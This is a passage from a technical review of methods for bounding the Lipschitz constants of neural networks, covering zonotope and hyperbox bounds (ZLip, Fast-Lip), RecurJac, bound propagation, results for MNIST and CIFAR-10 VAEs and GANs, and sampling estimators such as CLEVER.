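The relaxation simplifies further for the generator norms because every range is symmetric, so l = −u and the line is flat at height u. The result is the sum of the half-widths of all code coordinates, which equals the sum of the absolute values of all entries of E. A hyperbox around the final zonotope gives the same number, so the linear program does not improve on it here.

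This step can be loose even for a linear generator. Take g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). Its exact constant is 2, because |v₁ + v₂| + |v₁ − v₂| is twice the larger of |v₁| and |v₂|, but the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries add up to 4. By Khintchine's inequality, this step overestimates the constant by a factor of at most √(2k), where k is the length of the code. That factor is about 6 for a code of 20 numbers and 14 for a code of 100.

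A short code makes the relaxation unnecessary. Each choice of signs for the k code coordinates turns the ℓ1 norm into a linear function, whose maximum the zonotope formula gives directly. Trying all 2^k choices is feasible for a code of 20 numbers but not for one of 100.

Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, describe the ℓ1 problem as fixed-parameter tractable, meaning the exponential part of the running time depends only on the dimension. They prove that the Euclidean version is W[1]-hard, which rules out such an algorithm under standard assumptions. The last step is therefore easier when codes are measured with the ℓ∞ norm than with the Euclidean norm. But a short code doesn't make the whole problem easy. For constants that use the same norm for inputs and outputs, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope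 Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a running time for ReLU networks whose exponent grows in proportion to the input dimension.

### A worked example

The toy generator g(z) = (z, |z|), whose exact constant is 2, is small enough to bound by hand. With ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) as its hidden neurons, its weight matrices are

W₁ = (1, −1)ᵀ,  W₂ = [1 −1; 1 1].

Over the region from −1 to 1, both neurons have inputs between −1 and 1, so both are unstable, and their slopes d₁ and d₂ can each be anywhere from 0 to 1. Hyperboxes and zonotopes give the same result up to this point. The table shows the backward pass, where e₁ and e₂ are the new margins and vary independently between −1 and 1.

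| Backward step | Hyperboxes | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel weights | p₁ and p₂, each from −1 to 1 | p₁ and p₂, each from −1 to 1 |
| Multiply by W₂ᵀ | two entries, each independently from −2 to 2 | p₁ + p₂ and p₂ − p₁ |
| Multiply by the slopes | two entries, each independently from −2 to 2 | (p₁ + p₂)/2 + e₁ and (p₂ − p₁)/2 + e₂ |
| Multiply by W₁ᵀ | −4 to 4 | p₁ + e₁ − e₂, from −3 to 3 |
| Bound | 4 | 3 |

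After the first multiplication, the entries are s₁ = p₁ + p₂ and s₂ = p₂ − p₁. The final gradient is d₁s₁ − d₂s₂. Since |s₁| + |s₂| is at most 2, no choice of slopes between 0 and 1 can make the gradient exceed the exact constant of 2, even if both neurons are on at once.

The multiplication by W₂ᵀ makes the hyperbox bound 2 too high. The entry s₁ is 2 only when p = (1, 1), and s₂ is −2 only when p = (1, −1). The possible pairs (s₁, s₂) form a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The smallest hyperbox around this diamond also contains the point (2, −2), where each neuron contributes 2. The later steps add no excess.

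The zonotope reproduces the diamond exactly, and its excess of 1 comes from the slopes. At p = (1, 1), s₂ is 0, so d₂s₂ is 0 whatever the slope is. But the parallelogram has the same height everywhere, so it allows d₂s₂ to range from −1 to 1 there. The first neuron contributes 2, and the margin of the second adds 1.

The product of layer norms happens to be exact here. With the ℓ∞ norm on the hidden layer, the first layer has norm 1 and the second has norm 2, which gives a product of 2. ZLip's more detailed calculation therefore isn't guaranteed to give a smaller bound than the simple product. Replacing the second norm with the sum of the absolute weights, which is easier to compute for a large layer, would give a bound of 4.

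On the region from 0.5 to 1, the first neuron is always on and the second is always off. The slopes are exactly 1 and 0, so the parallelograms have no margin. The final gradient is p₁ + p₂, and its maximum of 2 is exact. With a single code number, the norm step is also exact. Hyperboxes also give 2 here, because only one neuron contributes. In larger networks, hyperboxes can be loose even when every neuron is stable, because they lose information at each affine layer.

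### Fast-Lip as the hyperbox version

According to Jordan and Dimakis, replacing zonotopes with hyperboxes in both passes turns ZLip into Fast-Lip. A hyperbox stores only two numbers per coordinate, regardless of how many neurons are unstable. Weng and colleagues designed Fast-Lip for classifiers, to certify how much an image can change without changing the predicted class. In 2018, their methods handled networks of up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on one processor core.

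For the same slope ranges, ZLip's backward pass never gives a larger bound than the hyperbox version. When a coordinate with half-width r is multiplied by a slope between α and β, its new half-width is βr in both versions. Affine layers then widen the zonotope's ranges by no more than they widen the hyperbox's.

Jordan and Dimakis also tested mixed versions, with zonotopes in one direction and hyperboxes in the other. On small classifiers with two inputs, zonotopes in the forward pass mattered more as the networks grew, while the backward pass became more important as the region grew. They explain that in a large region most neurons are unstable whichever shape is used, so better forward ranges determine few extra slopes. On MNIST decoders, neither mixed version was always better, though the larger decoders tended to gain more from forward zonotopes. Better ranges also help exact methods,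 and the exact solver LipMIP ran up to 100 times faster when ZLip's forward ranges replaced intervals.

### RecurJac: using known signs

Another line of work bounds the Jacobian one output at a time. In 2018, RecurJac improved on Fast-Lip by using the signs of partial derivatives. Suppose an output's derivative with respect to a hidden neuron is positive throughout the region, and the neuron has a positive weight on some input. The output's derivative with respect to that input is then largest when the neuron's slope is at the top of its range. RecurJac can therefore fix the slope at that value, multiply it into the neighbouring weight matrices, and merge two layers into one. It then repeats this on the shallower network. For derivatives whose sign is unknown, it uses the worst case of the interval.

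Zhang and colleagues found regional bounds up to two orders of magnitude smaller than Fast-Lip's. The recursion multiplies the amount of computation by at most the number of layers. On a ten-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, one regional bound took 10.5 seconds, while the simpler method took 2.4 seconds.

### A tighter relaxation of slope times gradient

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues, replaces RecurJac's intervals with linear functions. The method builds an extended network that runs the original network, then its backpropagation, and finally computes the Jacobian's norm. It then works backward from the norm, replacing each nonlinear step with a linear upper or lower bound. According to a 2026 tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, one such pass is like ordinary backpropagation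 and takes a similar amount of time, but uses a linear bound instead of the derivative at each step.

The main nonlinearity is again a slope times a gradient entry. If the entry J lies between L and U, with L < 0 < U, and the slope d lies between 0 and 1, the product satisfies

L(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ dJ ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

RecurJac uses the constants L and U as the lower and upper bounds. The area between the two sloping lines is half the area between these constants. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of valid lines is tighter at any point inside the interval. When L = −U, the sloping lines are the edges of ZLip's parallelogram. For asymmetric ranges, the two relaxations differ because a parallelogram's opposite edges must be parallel and the sloping lines are not.

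Using the best relaxation for each neuron does not always give the best bound for the whole network. On a two-layer test network with an exact Lipschitz constant of 15.42, RecurJac's bound was 15.45 and the new method's was 16.00. The new method gave tighter bounds than RecurJac in deeper networks. With eight layers of 32 neurons, its bound was 36, compared with 195 for RecurJac and 181 for the product of layer norms.

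If time allows, branch and bound can lower the bound, as in LipBaB. The method chooses which unstable neuron to split by estimating how much each split would help, based on the area between the two lines and the neuron's effect on the final bound. In the two-layer example above, branch and bound reached the exact Lipschitz constant.

As Shi and colleagues describe it, each split leaves the ranges of the other neurons unchanged, so impossible combinations can remain. In the toy generator (z, |z|), the first pixel's slope is d₁ + d₂. Splitting on both neurons still leaves the case where both are on, which gives a slope of 2, although the true slope is always 1. Cutting the code region at z = 0 would avoid this, because it makes both neurons stable on each side.

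### Results on image classifiers

In 2022, Shi and colleagues tested their method on classifiers, using the ℓ∞ norm for both inputs and outputs. The table gives average bounds for regions around 100 test images, computed without branch and bound. TinyImageNet is a set of small colour photographs in 200 classes.

| Classifier | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
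| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers, convolutional | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 |

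The new method's advantage over RecurJac ranges from a factor of 1.6 on the smallest network to 28 on the six-layer TinyImageNet classifier. Its bounds also rise steeply with depth. Two extra convolutional layers raised the CIFAR-10 bound 56-fold, and without exact values we can't tell how much of that increase comes from a larger Lipschitz constant and how much from a looser bound.

Branch and bound reduced the Lipschitz bound for the fully connected MNIST network, which has 40 hidden neurons, from 688 to 397 in under a minute. On the convolutional MNIST network, which has almost 9,000 hidden neurons, a minute of the same method lowered the bound by 0.3%.

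*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes the method as nearly as tight as mixed-integer programming while scaling to larger models. The evidence that it is nearly exact comes from small networks where an exact solver could finish. On one with 64 neurons per hidden layer and a region of radius 0.05, for example, the exact constant was 15.71 and the bound was 16.00, or 15.82 with branch and bound. At radius 0.2, the exact solver, LipMIP, ran out of time. The method's bound was 40.34, worse than the 33.02 from multiplying layer norms, but branch and bound lowered it to 32.70. Shi and colleagues also say that networks with tens of convolutional layers, such as ResNets on ImageNet, remained difficult.

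### What working pixel by pixel means for a generator

Bounding each output separately works well for the norms in these tests. When inputs and outputs are both measured in ℓ∞, the norm of a Jacobian is its largest row sum of absolute entries, so one can bound each row and keep the largest bound. The norms used for generators include the change in every pixel, not only the largest change, so one would have to add up the bounds for all the rows.

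Adding the separate bounds for each pixel ignores that all pixels respond to the same code. For the toy generator's two pixels, the sum is 3. This is too high because the first pixel's slope reaches its maximum only if both neurons are on, and the second's only if exactly one is, so no code can maximize both. ZLip's bound is also 3, but it is too high for a different reason.

Even with every slope fixed, adding the row totals gives the sum of the absolute values of all Jacobian entries, as if the direction of movement in code space could differ for each pixel. ZLip's linear-programming relaxation gives the same sum in that case. But checking sign patterns or using the semidefinite relaxation can lower ZLip's bound, because its final zonotope describes all pixels together, which separate row totals do not.

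One advantage of working by rows is that many derivatives of a single pixel keep the same sign across the region, and RecurJac can use those signs to fix slopes. ZLip handles p and −p together, so its backward ranges always include both signs. The RecurJac experiments and those of Shi and colleagues cover only classifiers, so it is an open question which effect matters more for a trained generator.

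The number of pixels also affects how long the calculation takes. RecurJac repeats its backward calculation for every output, so 10 times for a CIFAR-10 classifier but 3,072 times for a CIFAR-10 generator. It also has a forward version that repeats the calculation for every input. On the ten-layer classifier, which has 3,072 inputs, the forward versions took at least an hour. A generator whose input is a 100-number code would need only 100 repetitions, so the forward version would be the natural choice.

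The method of Shi and colleagues computes upper and lower bounds on the derivative of every output with respect to every neuron in most hidden layers. For 3,072 pixels and a layer of 512 neurons, that is about 1.6 million pairs of bounds. Each pair needs its own backward propagation, although a graphics processor can run many at once. ZLip's matrices are no smaller, because they start with one column per pixel, but ZLip covers all the pixels with only one matrix multiplication per layer and one parallelogram per neuron.

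## What bounds do VAEs and GANs trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 receive?

In 2021, Jordan and Dimakis computed certified bounds for sixteen generators, eight trained on MNIST and eight on CIFAR-10, over boxes of codes that extend 0.05 from the centre in each coordinate. ZLip's average bounds range from 681 to about 8,400 for the twelve VAE decoders and from 434,000 to 15.5 million for the four GAN generators. For almost all pairs of codes in such a box, the GAN bounds are too large to rule out any difference between the two generated images.

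### The sixteen generators

The eight designs are the same for both datasets except for the image size. The table lists the layers between the code and the image. A transposed convolution is a convolutional layer that enlarges a small grid of values. DCGAN stands for deep convolutional GAN.

| Generator | Code length | Hidden layers | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small VAE | 20 | 200, 400 | ReLU |
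| Medium VAE | 50 | 100, 200, 400 | ReLU |
| Big VAE | 100 | 200, 200, 200, 200, 400 | ReLU |
| Convolutional VAE | 50 | 800, then a transposed convolution with 16 channels | ReLU |
| Medium tanh VAE | 50 | 100, 200, 400 | tanh |
| Convolutional tanh VAE | 50 | 800, then a transposed convolution with 16 channels | tanh |
| Fully connected GAN | 100 | 256, 512, 1,024 | ReLU |
| DCGAN | 100 | transposed convolutions with 256, 128 and 64 channels | ReLU |

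The code lengths in the table come from the layer lists of Jordan and Dimakis, because the length of 20 they state fits only the small VAE. Code length matters when comparing generators. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every code coordinate can change at once, so a longer code can by itself raise the Lipschitz constant.

Jordan and Dimakis trained the VAEs for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and the GANs for 25, both with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001. The VAEs used the usual loss, which adds a reconstruction error (binary cross-entropy) to a penalty that keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard Gaussian. They trained the networks on a machine with two GeForce RTX 2070 graphics cards but computed all the bounds on its Intel i7-9700K processor.

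### Bounds for boxes of radius 0.05

The boxes surround encoded test images for the VAEs and random codes for the GANs. The table gives average bounds in the generator norms (ℓ∞ for codes and ℓ1 for images). The ratio columns give Fast-Lip's bound divided by ZLip's.

| Generator | MNIST, ZLip | MNIST, Fast-Lip | Ratio | CIFAR-10, ZLip | CIFAR-10, Fast-Lip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small VAE | 681 | 6,300 | 10.3 | 4,070 | 11,300 | 2.8 |
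| Medium VAE | 2,390 | 1,060,000 | 1,024 | 8,280 | 1,060,000 | 134 |
| Big VAE | 6,560 | 57,100,000 | 46,746 | 8,390 (see below) | 17,400,000 | 2,228 |
| Convolutional VAE | 875 | 35,800 | 47.8 | 5,970 | 61,600 | 10.4 |
| Medium tanh VAE | 3,550 | 79,600 | 24.2 | 2,260 | 297,000 | 133 |
| Convolutional tanh VAE | 2,400 | 77,100 | 37.3 | 5,760 | 186,000 | 32.5 |
| Fully connected GAN | 15,500,000 | 295,000,000 | 53.0 | 12,400,000 | 121,000,000 | 10.0 |
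| DCGAN | 434,000 | 22,400,000 | 55.3 | 2,110,000 | 46,300,000 | 31.2 |

Jordan and Dimakis's paper misprints ZLip's bound for the big CIFAR-10 VAE as "8.39×10e", with a letter in place of the exponent. An exponent of 3 fits the rest of the row, because dividing Fast-Lip's bound of 17.4 million by 8,390 gives 2,074, close to the published ratio of 2,228. An exponent of 4 would give a ratio of 207.

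Jordan and Dimakis most likely computed a ratio for each region and then averaged the ratios, as they did in a related table. Dividing the Fast-Lip average by the ZLip average doesn't reproduce the published ratios. For the big MNIST VAE, it gives about 8,700 instead of 46,746. The two methods can differ this much because a few regions with small ZLip values can raise the average ratio. If Fast-Lip gives 100,000 in each of two regions and ZLip gives 100 in one and 1,000 in the other, the ratios are 1,000 and 100, which average 550, but the ratio of the averages is only 182.

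The published ratio is the larger of the two in all fifteen rows without a misprint. If it is a mean of ratios, ZLip's advantage over Fast-Lip tends to be greatest in the regions where ZLip's own bound is smallest. Jordan and Dimakis describe the improvement as up to three orders of magnitude, but both ways of calculating it give a larger improvement for the big MNIST VAE.

ZLip took between 0.5 and 10.3 seconds per region on an ordinary desktop processor and was slowest on the convolutional VAE trained on CIFAR-10. Fast-Lip took between 0.002 and 0.08 seconds and was usually at least several hundred times faster than ZLip.

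The largest differences in the table are between VAEs and GANs. The big VAE and the fully connected GAN both take codes of 100 numbers, and the VAE has more hidden layers, yet on MNIST the GAN's bound is about 2,400 times larger. Code length and depth therefore don't explain the difference. The GAN also has wider layers, was trained differently, and has boxes around random codes instead of encoded images, but the experiments don't separate the effects of these differences. Replacing ReLU with tanh raised ZLip's bound for both MNIST designs and lowered it for both CIFAR-10 designs.

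### When is a bound too large to be informative?

Two MNIST images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 784 in total. In a box of radius 0.05, the most distant codes are 0.1 apart, so a certified bound L limits the difference between their images to 0.1 × L. If L is above 7,840, this limit exceeds 784 and is weaker than the limit already set by the pixel range. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values, the threshold is 30,720. Both thresholds double if pixel values range from −1 to 1.

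The VAEs' pixel values should lie between 0 and 1, since binary cross-entropy requires it. The DCGAN ends in a tanh, so its pixel values lie between −1 and 1. The layer list of the fully connected GAN doesn't include a final activation, so the next table uses the wider range, −1 to 1, for it. The table shows the largest total change that ZLip's average bound allows within a box, and compares it with the largest change the pixel range allows.

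| Generator | MNIST, allowed change | Compared with maximum | CIFAR-10, allowed change | Compared with maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small VAE | 68 | 9% | 407 | 13% |
| Medium VAE | 239 | 30% | 828 | 27% |
| Big VAE | 656 | 84% | 839 | 27% |
| Convolutional VAE | 88 | 11% | 597 | 19% |
| Medium tanh VAE | 355 | 45% | 226 | 7% |
| Convolutional tanh VAE | 240 | 31% | 576 | 19% |
| Fully connected GAN | 1,550,000 | 990 times | 1,240,000 | 200 times |
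| DCGAN | 43,400 | 28 times | 211,000 | 34 times |

All twelve VAEs pass the test on average, and all four GANs fail it. Fast-Lip's bounds pass only for the two small VAEs, at 80% of the maximum on MNIST and 37% on CIFAR-10. For the other ten VAEs, the zonotope bounds rule something out and Fast-Lip's do not.

The missing detail about the final activation doesn't change the conclusion that the GANs' bounds are too large. If the fully connected GAN's bound leaves out a final sigmoid, including it would lower the bound by at least a factor of four, because a sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼. The bound would still be about a hundred times too large on CIFAR-10 and several hundred times too large on MNIST.

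Failing the test does not make a bound wrong or prove that it is loose. A generator that turns a pixel from black to white over a very short distance has a large Lipschitz constant. The GANs' bounds are also still informative for very close codes. On MNIST, the average bound becomes informative when no coordinate differs by more than about 0.0036 for the DCGAN, or about 0.0001 for the fully connected GAN.

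Passing the test is also a weak result. The average MNIST pixel value is about 0.13, so the pixel values of a typical digit sum to roughly 100. Replacing one such digit with another that shares none of its strokes would change the image by about 200. The small VAE's limit of 68 and the convolutional VAE's limit of 88 rule out that replacement anywhere in an average box. The other four MNIST VAEs have limits above 200, which are too high to rule it out.

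The published figures are averages, so some regions could fail the test even when the average passes. In the table, the small MNIST VAE's average bound is 9% of the threshold. Bounds can't be negative, so at most 9% of its tested regions can have bounds above the threshold, and at least 91% have an informative bound. The same reasoning guarantees only 16% for the big MNIST VAE. A few very large bounds could also raise a GAN's average above the threshold, so a failing average doesn't show that every region fails.

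### What happens when the region changes size

Jordan and Dimakis varied the radius for several VAEs and plotted the results for the medium MNIST VAE and the small CIFAR-10 VAE. The bounds from both ZLip and Fast-Lip rose with the radius. ZLip slowed as more neurons became unstable, while Fast-Lip's running time stayed about the same.

A larger radius therefore weakens the guarantee in two ways, because the codes can be farther apart and the bound per unit of distance is also higher. Even if the bounds stayed constant as the radius grew, the big MNIST VAE, with a bound of 6,560, would fail the test above a radius of 0.06, the medium VAE above 0.16 and the small one above 0.58. Because the bounds rise with the radius, the true limits are lower.

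Fast-Lip is the version of ZLip with hyperboxes in both passes. Versions with hyperboxes in only one pass show where ZLip's advantage over Fast-Lip comes from. The table gives the mean ratio of each version's bound to ZLip's for the three fully connected ReLU decoders on MNIST.

| Decoder | Radius | Hyperboxes in both passes | Hyperboxes forward only | Hyperboxes backward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
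| Small VAE | 0.01 | 7.85 | 1.33 | 5.89 |
| Small VAE | 0.1 | 9.39 | 3.08 | 3.11 |
| Medium VAE | 0.01 | 276 | 12.7 | 43.8 |
| Medium VAE | 0.1 | 411 | 51.8 | 12.3 |
| Big VAE | 0.01 | 4,239 | 123 | 85.7 |
| Big VAE | 0.1 | 26,018 | 1,358 | 26.6 |

Replacing zonotopes with hyperboxes in either the forward or the backward pass loosens the bound, and for the small VAE the two factors almost exactly multiply. At radius 0.01, the bound grows by a factor of 1.33 when only the forward pass uses hyperboxes, 5.89 when only the backward pass does, and 7.85 when both do, close to the product of 7.8. For the medium and big VAEs, the combined factor is smaller than the product but still far larger than either factor alone. Using zonotopes in only one pass therefore misses most of the improvement. For the big VAE at radius 0.1, the better of the two versions that do this gives a bound about 27 times ZLip's.

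When the radius increased from 0.01 to 0.1, forward zonotopes helped more for all three decoders and backward zonotopes helped less. Jordan and Dimakis found the reverse on small two-input classifiers, where the backward pass mattered more as the region grew. The two results are compatible if forward zonotopes help most at intermediate radii. Zonotopes and hyperboxes can both show that almost every neuron is stable in a tiny box, but neither can in a very large one. At radii in between, the narrower ranges from zonotopes can determine the state of neurons that hyperboxes leave uncertain.

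Fast-Lip's results fit the same explanation. Jordan and Dimakis's tables show its gap from ZLip peaking at intermediate radii, although they describe the gap as largest at small radii. For the medium MNIST VAE, the mean ratio of Fast-Lip's bound to ZLip's is 276 at radius 0.01, 1,024 at 0.05 and 411 at 0.1. The ratios for the small and big VAEs also peak at 0.05. On a two-input classifier with six hidden layers, Fast-Lip's bound was 9 times ZLip's at radius 0.01, 24 times at 0.05 and 5 times at radius 1. A few regions with extreme ratios can shift these means, so exactly where the peak falls is uncertain.

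### How much of code space the bounds cover

The tested boxes cover a tiny part of the space from which a generator's codes are drawn. Even a box at the centre of a 20-dimensional standard Gaussian, where the density is highest, has a probability of only about 10⁻²⁸. Covering the cube from −3 to 3 in every coordinate would take about 4 × 10³⁵ boxes of this size. The bounds are therefore guaranteed only for the sampled boxes, and their average is only an estimate of the bounds for other boxes.

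Joining boxes end to end along a line extends a guarantee only a short way, because the limits for successive steps add up. If every box between two codes had the small MNIST VAE's average bound of 681, the total would reach the maximum possible change of 784 once the codes differed by 1.15 in their most different coordinate. For two random codes of 20 numbers, that difference is typically about 3.

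The results also cover only one trained network for each design and dataset, so they don't show how much the bounds would vary with different random starting weights. A difference of 20% or 30% between two rows may therefore be due to chance. Jordan and Dimakis don't report image quality, which would help to interpret the bounds, because a generator that always produced the same blurred picture would have a very low Lipschitz constant.

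### Later bounds for generators

As of December 2026, no later certified bounds appear to have been published for ordinary VAEs or GANs trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, although a search limited to arXiv may have missed some. The 2021 figures are still the main evidence. Others can compute the same kind of bound for their own generators with the public code in revbucket's GitHub repository *LipMIP + ZLip* (2020), whose tutorials have included ZLip since October 2022.

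Neither *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* nor Xu and Sivaranjani report experiments on image generators. Xu and Sivaranjani mention encoder–decoder networks as a possible use of their method, because it can bound any run of consecutive layers and so could bound a decoder separately.

Most work on VAE decoders either proves guarantees other than Lipschitz bounds or uses data other than MNIST and CIFAR-10. *diffGHOST* combines the Lipschitz constants of individual layers into a bound for a decoder of movement traces. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) bounds the decoder's worst-case error without using a Lipschitz constant. The method first finds a set of codes that contains the encoder's random draw with at least a chosen probability, then bounds the error over that set. Both steps are differentiable, so training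 can reduce the bound directly.

Two other methods set the decoder's Lipschitz constant before training. Barrett and colleagues did this to protect VAEs against adversarial changes to input images, and tested their method on MNIST. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation via Lipschitz-Regularised Variational Autoencoders* (2023) does it for privacy. Both bounds hold for all codes, but only because training restricts which decoders the VAE can learn.

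## How is local sensitivity estimated, and why can the estimate be too low?

Local sensitivity estimates are cheap to compute, but most of them can err only on the low side. The table lists the main ones.

| Estimator | What it returns | True lower bound on the Lipschitz constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled Jacobian norms | the largest norm among the sampled codes | yes |
| Finite differences | the largest ratio of image change to code change among sampled pairs | yes, apart from rounding |
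| Gradient ascent | the Jacobian norm at the code where the climb ends | yes, if that code is in the region |
| Perceptual path length | an average change along random paths | no, because it uses a different distance |
| CLEVER | the end point of a distribution fitted to sampled maxima | no, and it isn't an upper bound either |

### Measuring at chosen codes

The simplest estimator draws random codes from the region, computes the Jacobian at each one and keeps the largest norm. The result is a lower bound. Automatic differentiation can return wrong slopes at ReLU kinks, which could invalidate this bound, but a random code almost never lands on a kink.

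In the generator norms, even the norm at a single code takes a lot of computation to find exactly, but any one direction gives a valid lower bound. One method starts with a vector v of +1s and −1s and computes ‖J(x)v‖₁. It then sets p to the signs of J(x)v and replaces v with the signs of J(x)ᵀp. Repeating these steps never lowers the bound, and each round needs only two products with the Jacobian.

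Finite differences compare the images of two nearby codes and need no derivatives. Slopes between random pairs tend to be lower than gradient norms, because a pair has the full slope only if both codes lie in the steep area and the line between them points in the steepest direction. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses the worst case, where the function reaches its full slope at only one point. The two samples must then fall in two narrow cones that meet there. In n dimensions, a cone of length η and relative width χ has a volume proportional to χⁿ⁻¹ηⁿ, so suitable pairs quickly become rarer as the code's dimension n grows.

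Gradient ascent adjusts the code to increase the Jacobian norm. Luo and colleagues used it, with the Adam optimiser, to check the constants of activation functions, but they assume a twice-differentiable function, which a ReLU generator is not. A ReLU generator's Jacobian is constant on each flat-sided piece of code space, so the gradient of the norm is zero almost everywhere and ascent has no direction to follow. A final sigmoid makes the norm vary within a piece, but only through the slopes of the output layer. Even on a smooth generator, ascent can stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one.

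Perceptual path length is a common measure of smoothness for GANs. It comes from *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), the paper that introduced the StyleGAN generator. One draws two random codes, picks a random point on the path between them, and compares the image there with the image a tiny step further along. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) gives the formula as

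PPL = average of d(g(z(t)), g(z(t + ε))) / ε²,

where z(t) is the code a fraction t of the way along the path and ε is 0.0001. The distance d compares features that an image-recognition network extracts from the two pictures. It is a squared distance, hence the ε² in the denominator.

Path length differs from a Lipschitz constant because it uses a different distance, follows a random direction instead of the steepest one, and takes an average. NVIDIA's code for the measure, *perceptual path length* (2021), also discards values below the 1st percentile and above the 99th before averaging. Lightning AI's *Perceptual Path Length (PPL)*, which documents a widely used Python version, lists the same cut-offs as defaults, with 10,000 samples. Discarding these values makes the average more stable, but the upper cut-off removes the steepest values, which determine a Lipschitz constant.

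An average can be a better measure of typical behaviour. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) proposes one because a single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily high even if the function is almost constant elsewhere. An average, or a maximum over a few samples, is misleading only when it is treated as a bound for every code.

### How much of a region does a sample cover?

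Suppose a generator is steep only where every coordinate of its code lies in one particular half of its range. If the code has 20 coordinates, that region fills about a millionth of the box of possible codes. With 100 coordinates, it fills about one part in 10³⁰, and no feasible number of uniform samples would find it. Dividing the box into cells and sampling each one doesn't help, because just halving every side produces about 10³⁰ cells.

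*Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) compares sampled maxima with exact values from LipMIP on small classifiers that tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. For a network with one hidden layer of 8 units, the estimate from 5,000 samples was within 0.007% of the exact constant. For a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the best of five runs with 150,000 samples was 20.7% too low, and sampling took 12 seconds while the exact solver took 6. These classifiers have 784 inputs, far more than a latent code has, but are much smaller than any of the generators that Jordan and Dimakis tested.

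Nazarov and colleagues also tried adaptive sampling, which splits the region into parts and draws more samples where it has found large or highly variable gradients. This reduced the shortfall to 17.0% but took 45 seconds. Adaptive sampling is least useful when a steep area is surrounded by flat ones, because the small gradients nearby give it no reason to draw more samples there.

Statistical analysis can't turn a sample into a certified bound, because one can't estimate an upper bound on the constant without sampling every input, as *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) notes. A sample does limit how common steeper codes are. If N random codes all have slopes below some value, then with 95% confidence at most about 3/N of all codes exceed it. For 10,000 samples that is 0.03% of codes, but the sample doesn't limit how steep the generator is at those codes.

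Sampled maxima are still used for networks too large for better methods. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of compressed language models, uses both a sampled maximum and the product of layer constants. It describes the sampled value as more accurate but notes that this value reflects gradients only at specific points.

### CLEVER: extrapolating from sampled maxima

CLEVER tries to estimate how far the true maximum lies above the sampled ones. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed it for classifiers. Let h be the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class. The method proceeds as follows:

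1. Draw 1,024 random inputs from a ball around the image, compute the norm of h's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end point as the Lipschitz constant.

The third step rests on a theorem of extreme value theory. If the maximum of a growing batch settles into any limiting distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Gradient norms in the ball can't exceed the Lipschitz constant, so Weng and colleagues chose the family with a finite upper end. Its cumulative distribution is

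G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a,

where a is the end point, b the scale and c the shape. To apply the same idea to a generator, one would replace the gradient norm with the Jacobian norm.

The estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true maximum. The fitted end point must lie above every sampled maximum, so it can overshoot the true one. It can also fall short, because the fit uses only the sampled gradients. Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a statistical test, which it passed for almost all images. But the test compares the curve with the sampled maxima, so it can't detect a peak that none of the batches reached.

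Attacks show that the estimate can be too low. CLEVER divides h at the original image by the estimated constant to get a distance within which the predicted class should not change. If an attack changes the class at a shorter distance, h has fallen to zero faster than the estimated constant allows, so the true constant must be larger. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier, this happened on up to 25% of images in Euclidean distance. For the other two large classifiers, it happened on at most 4%. A 1996 method that uses slopes between pairs of points instead of gradients did much worse. On a small MNIST network with randomly chosen target classes, the distance it estimated as safe averaged 0.81 in the ℓ∞ norm, but one attack needed an average of only 0.17 to change the class.

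### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a function for which CLEVER fails completely. Take a sensitive network and round its input first, using the staircase

s(x) = ⌈cx⌉/c,

which has c steps per unit. With c = 255, this only reduces the input to 8-bit precision, and the network works almost as before. But the staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, and a random input almost never lands on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and CLEVER treats the network as constant.

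CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase with true jumps doesn't have. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramp takes up a fraction δ of each step, its slope is 1/δ, and a random value of x lands on a ramp with probability δ. When δ is one millionth, the staircase's true constant is a million, but 99% of the time, 10,000 samples all give a slope of zero. Narrowing the ramp raises the true constant and makes it harder to find by sampling.

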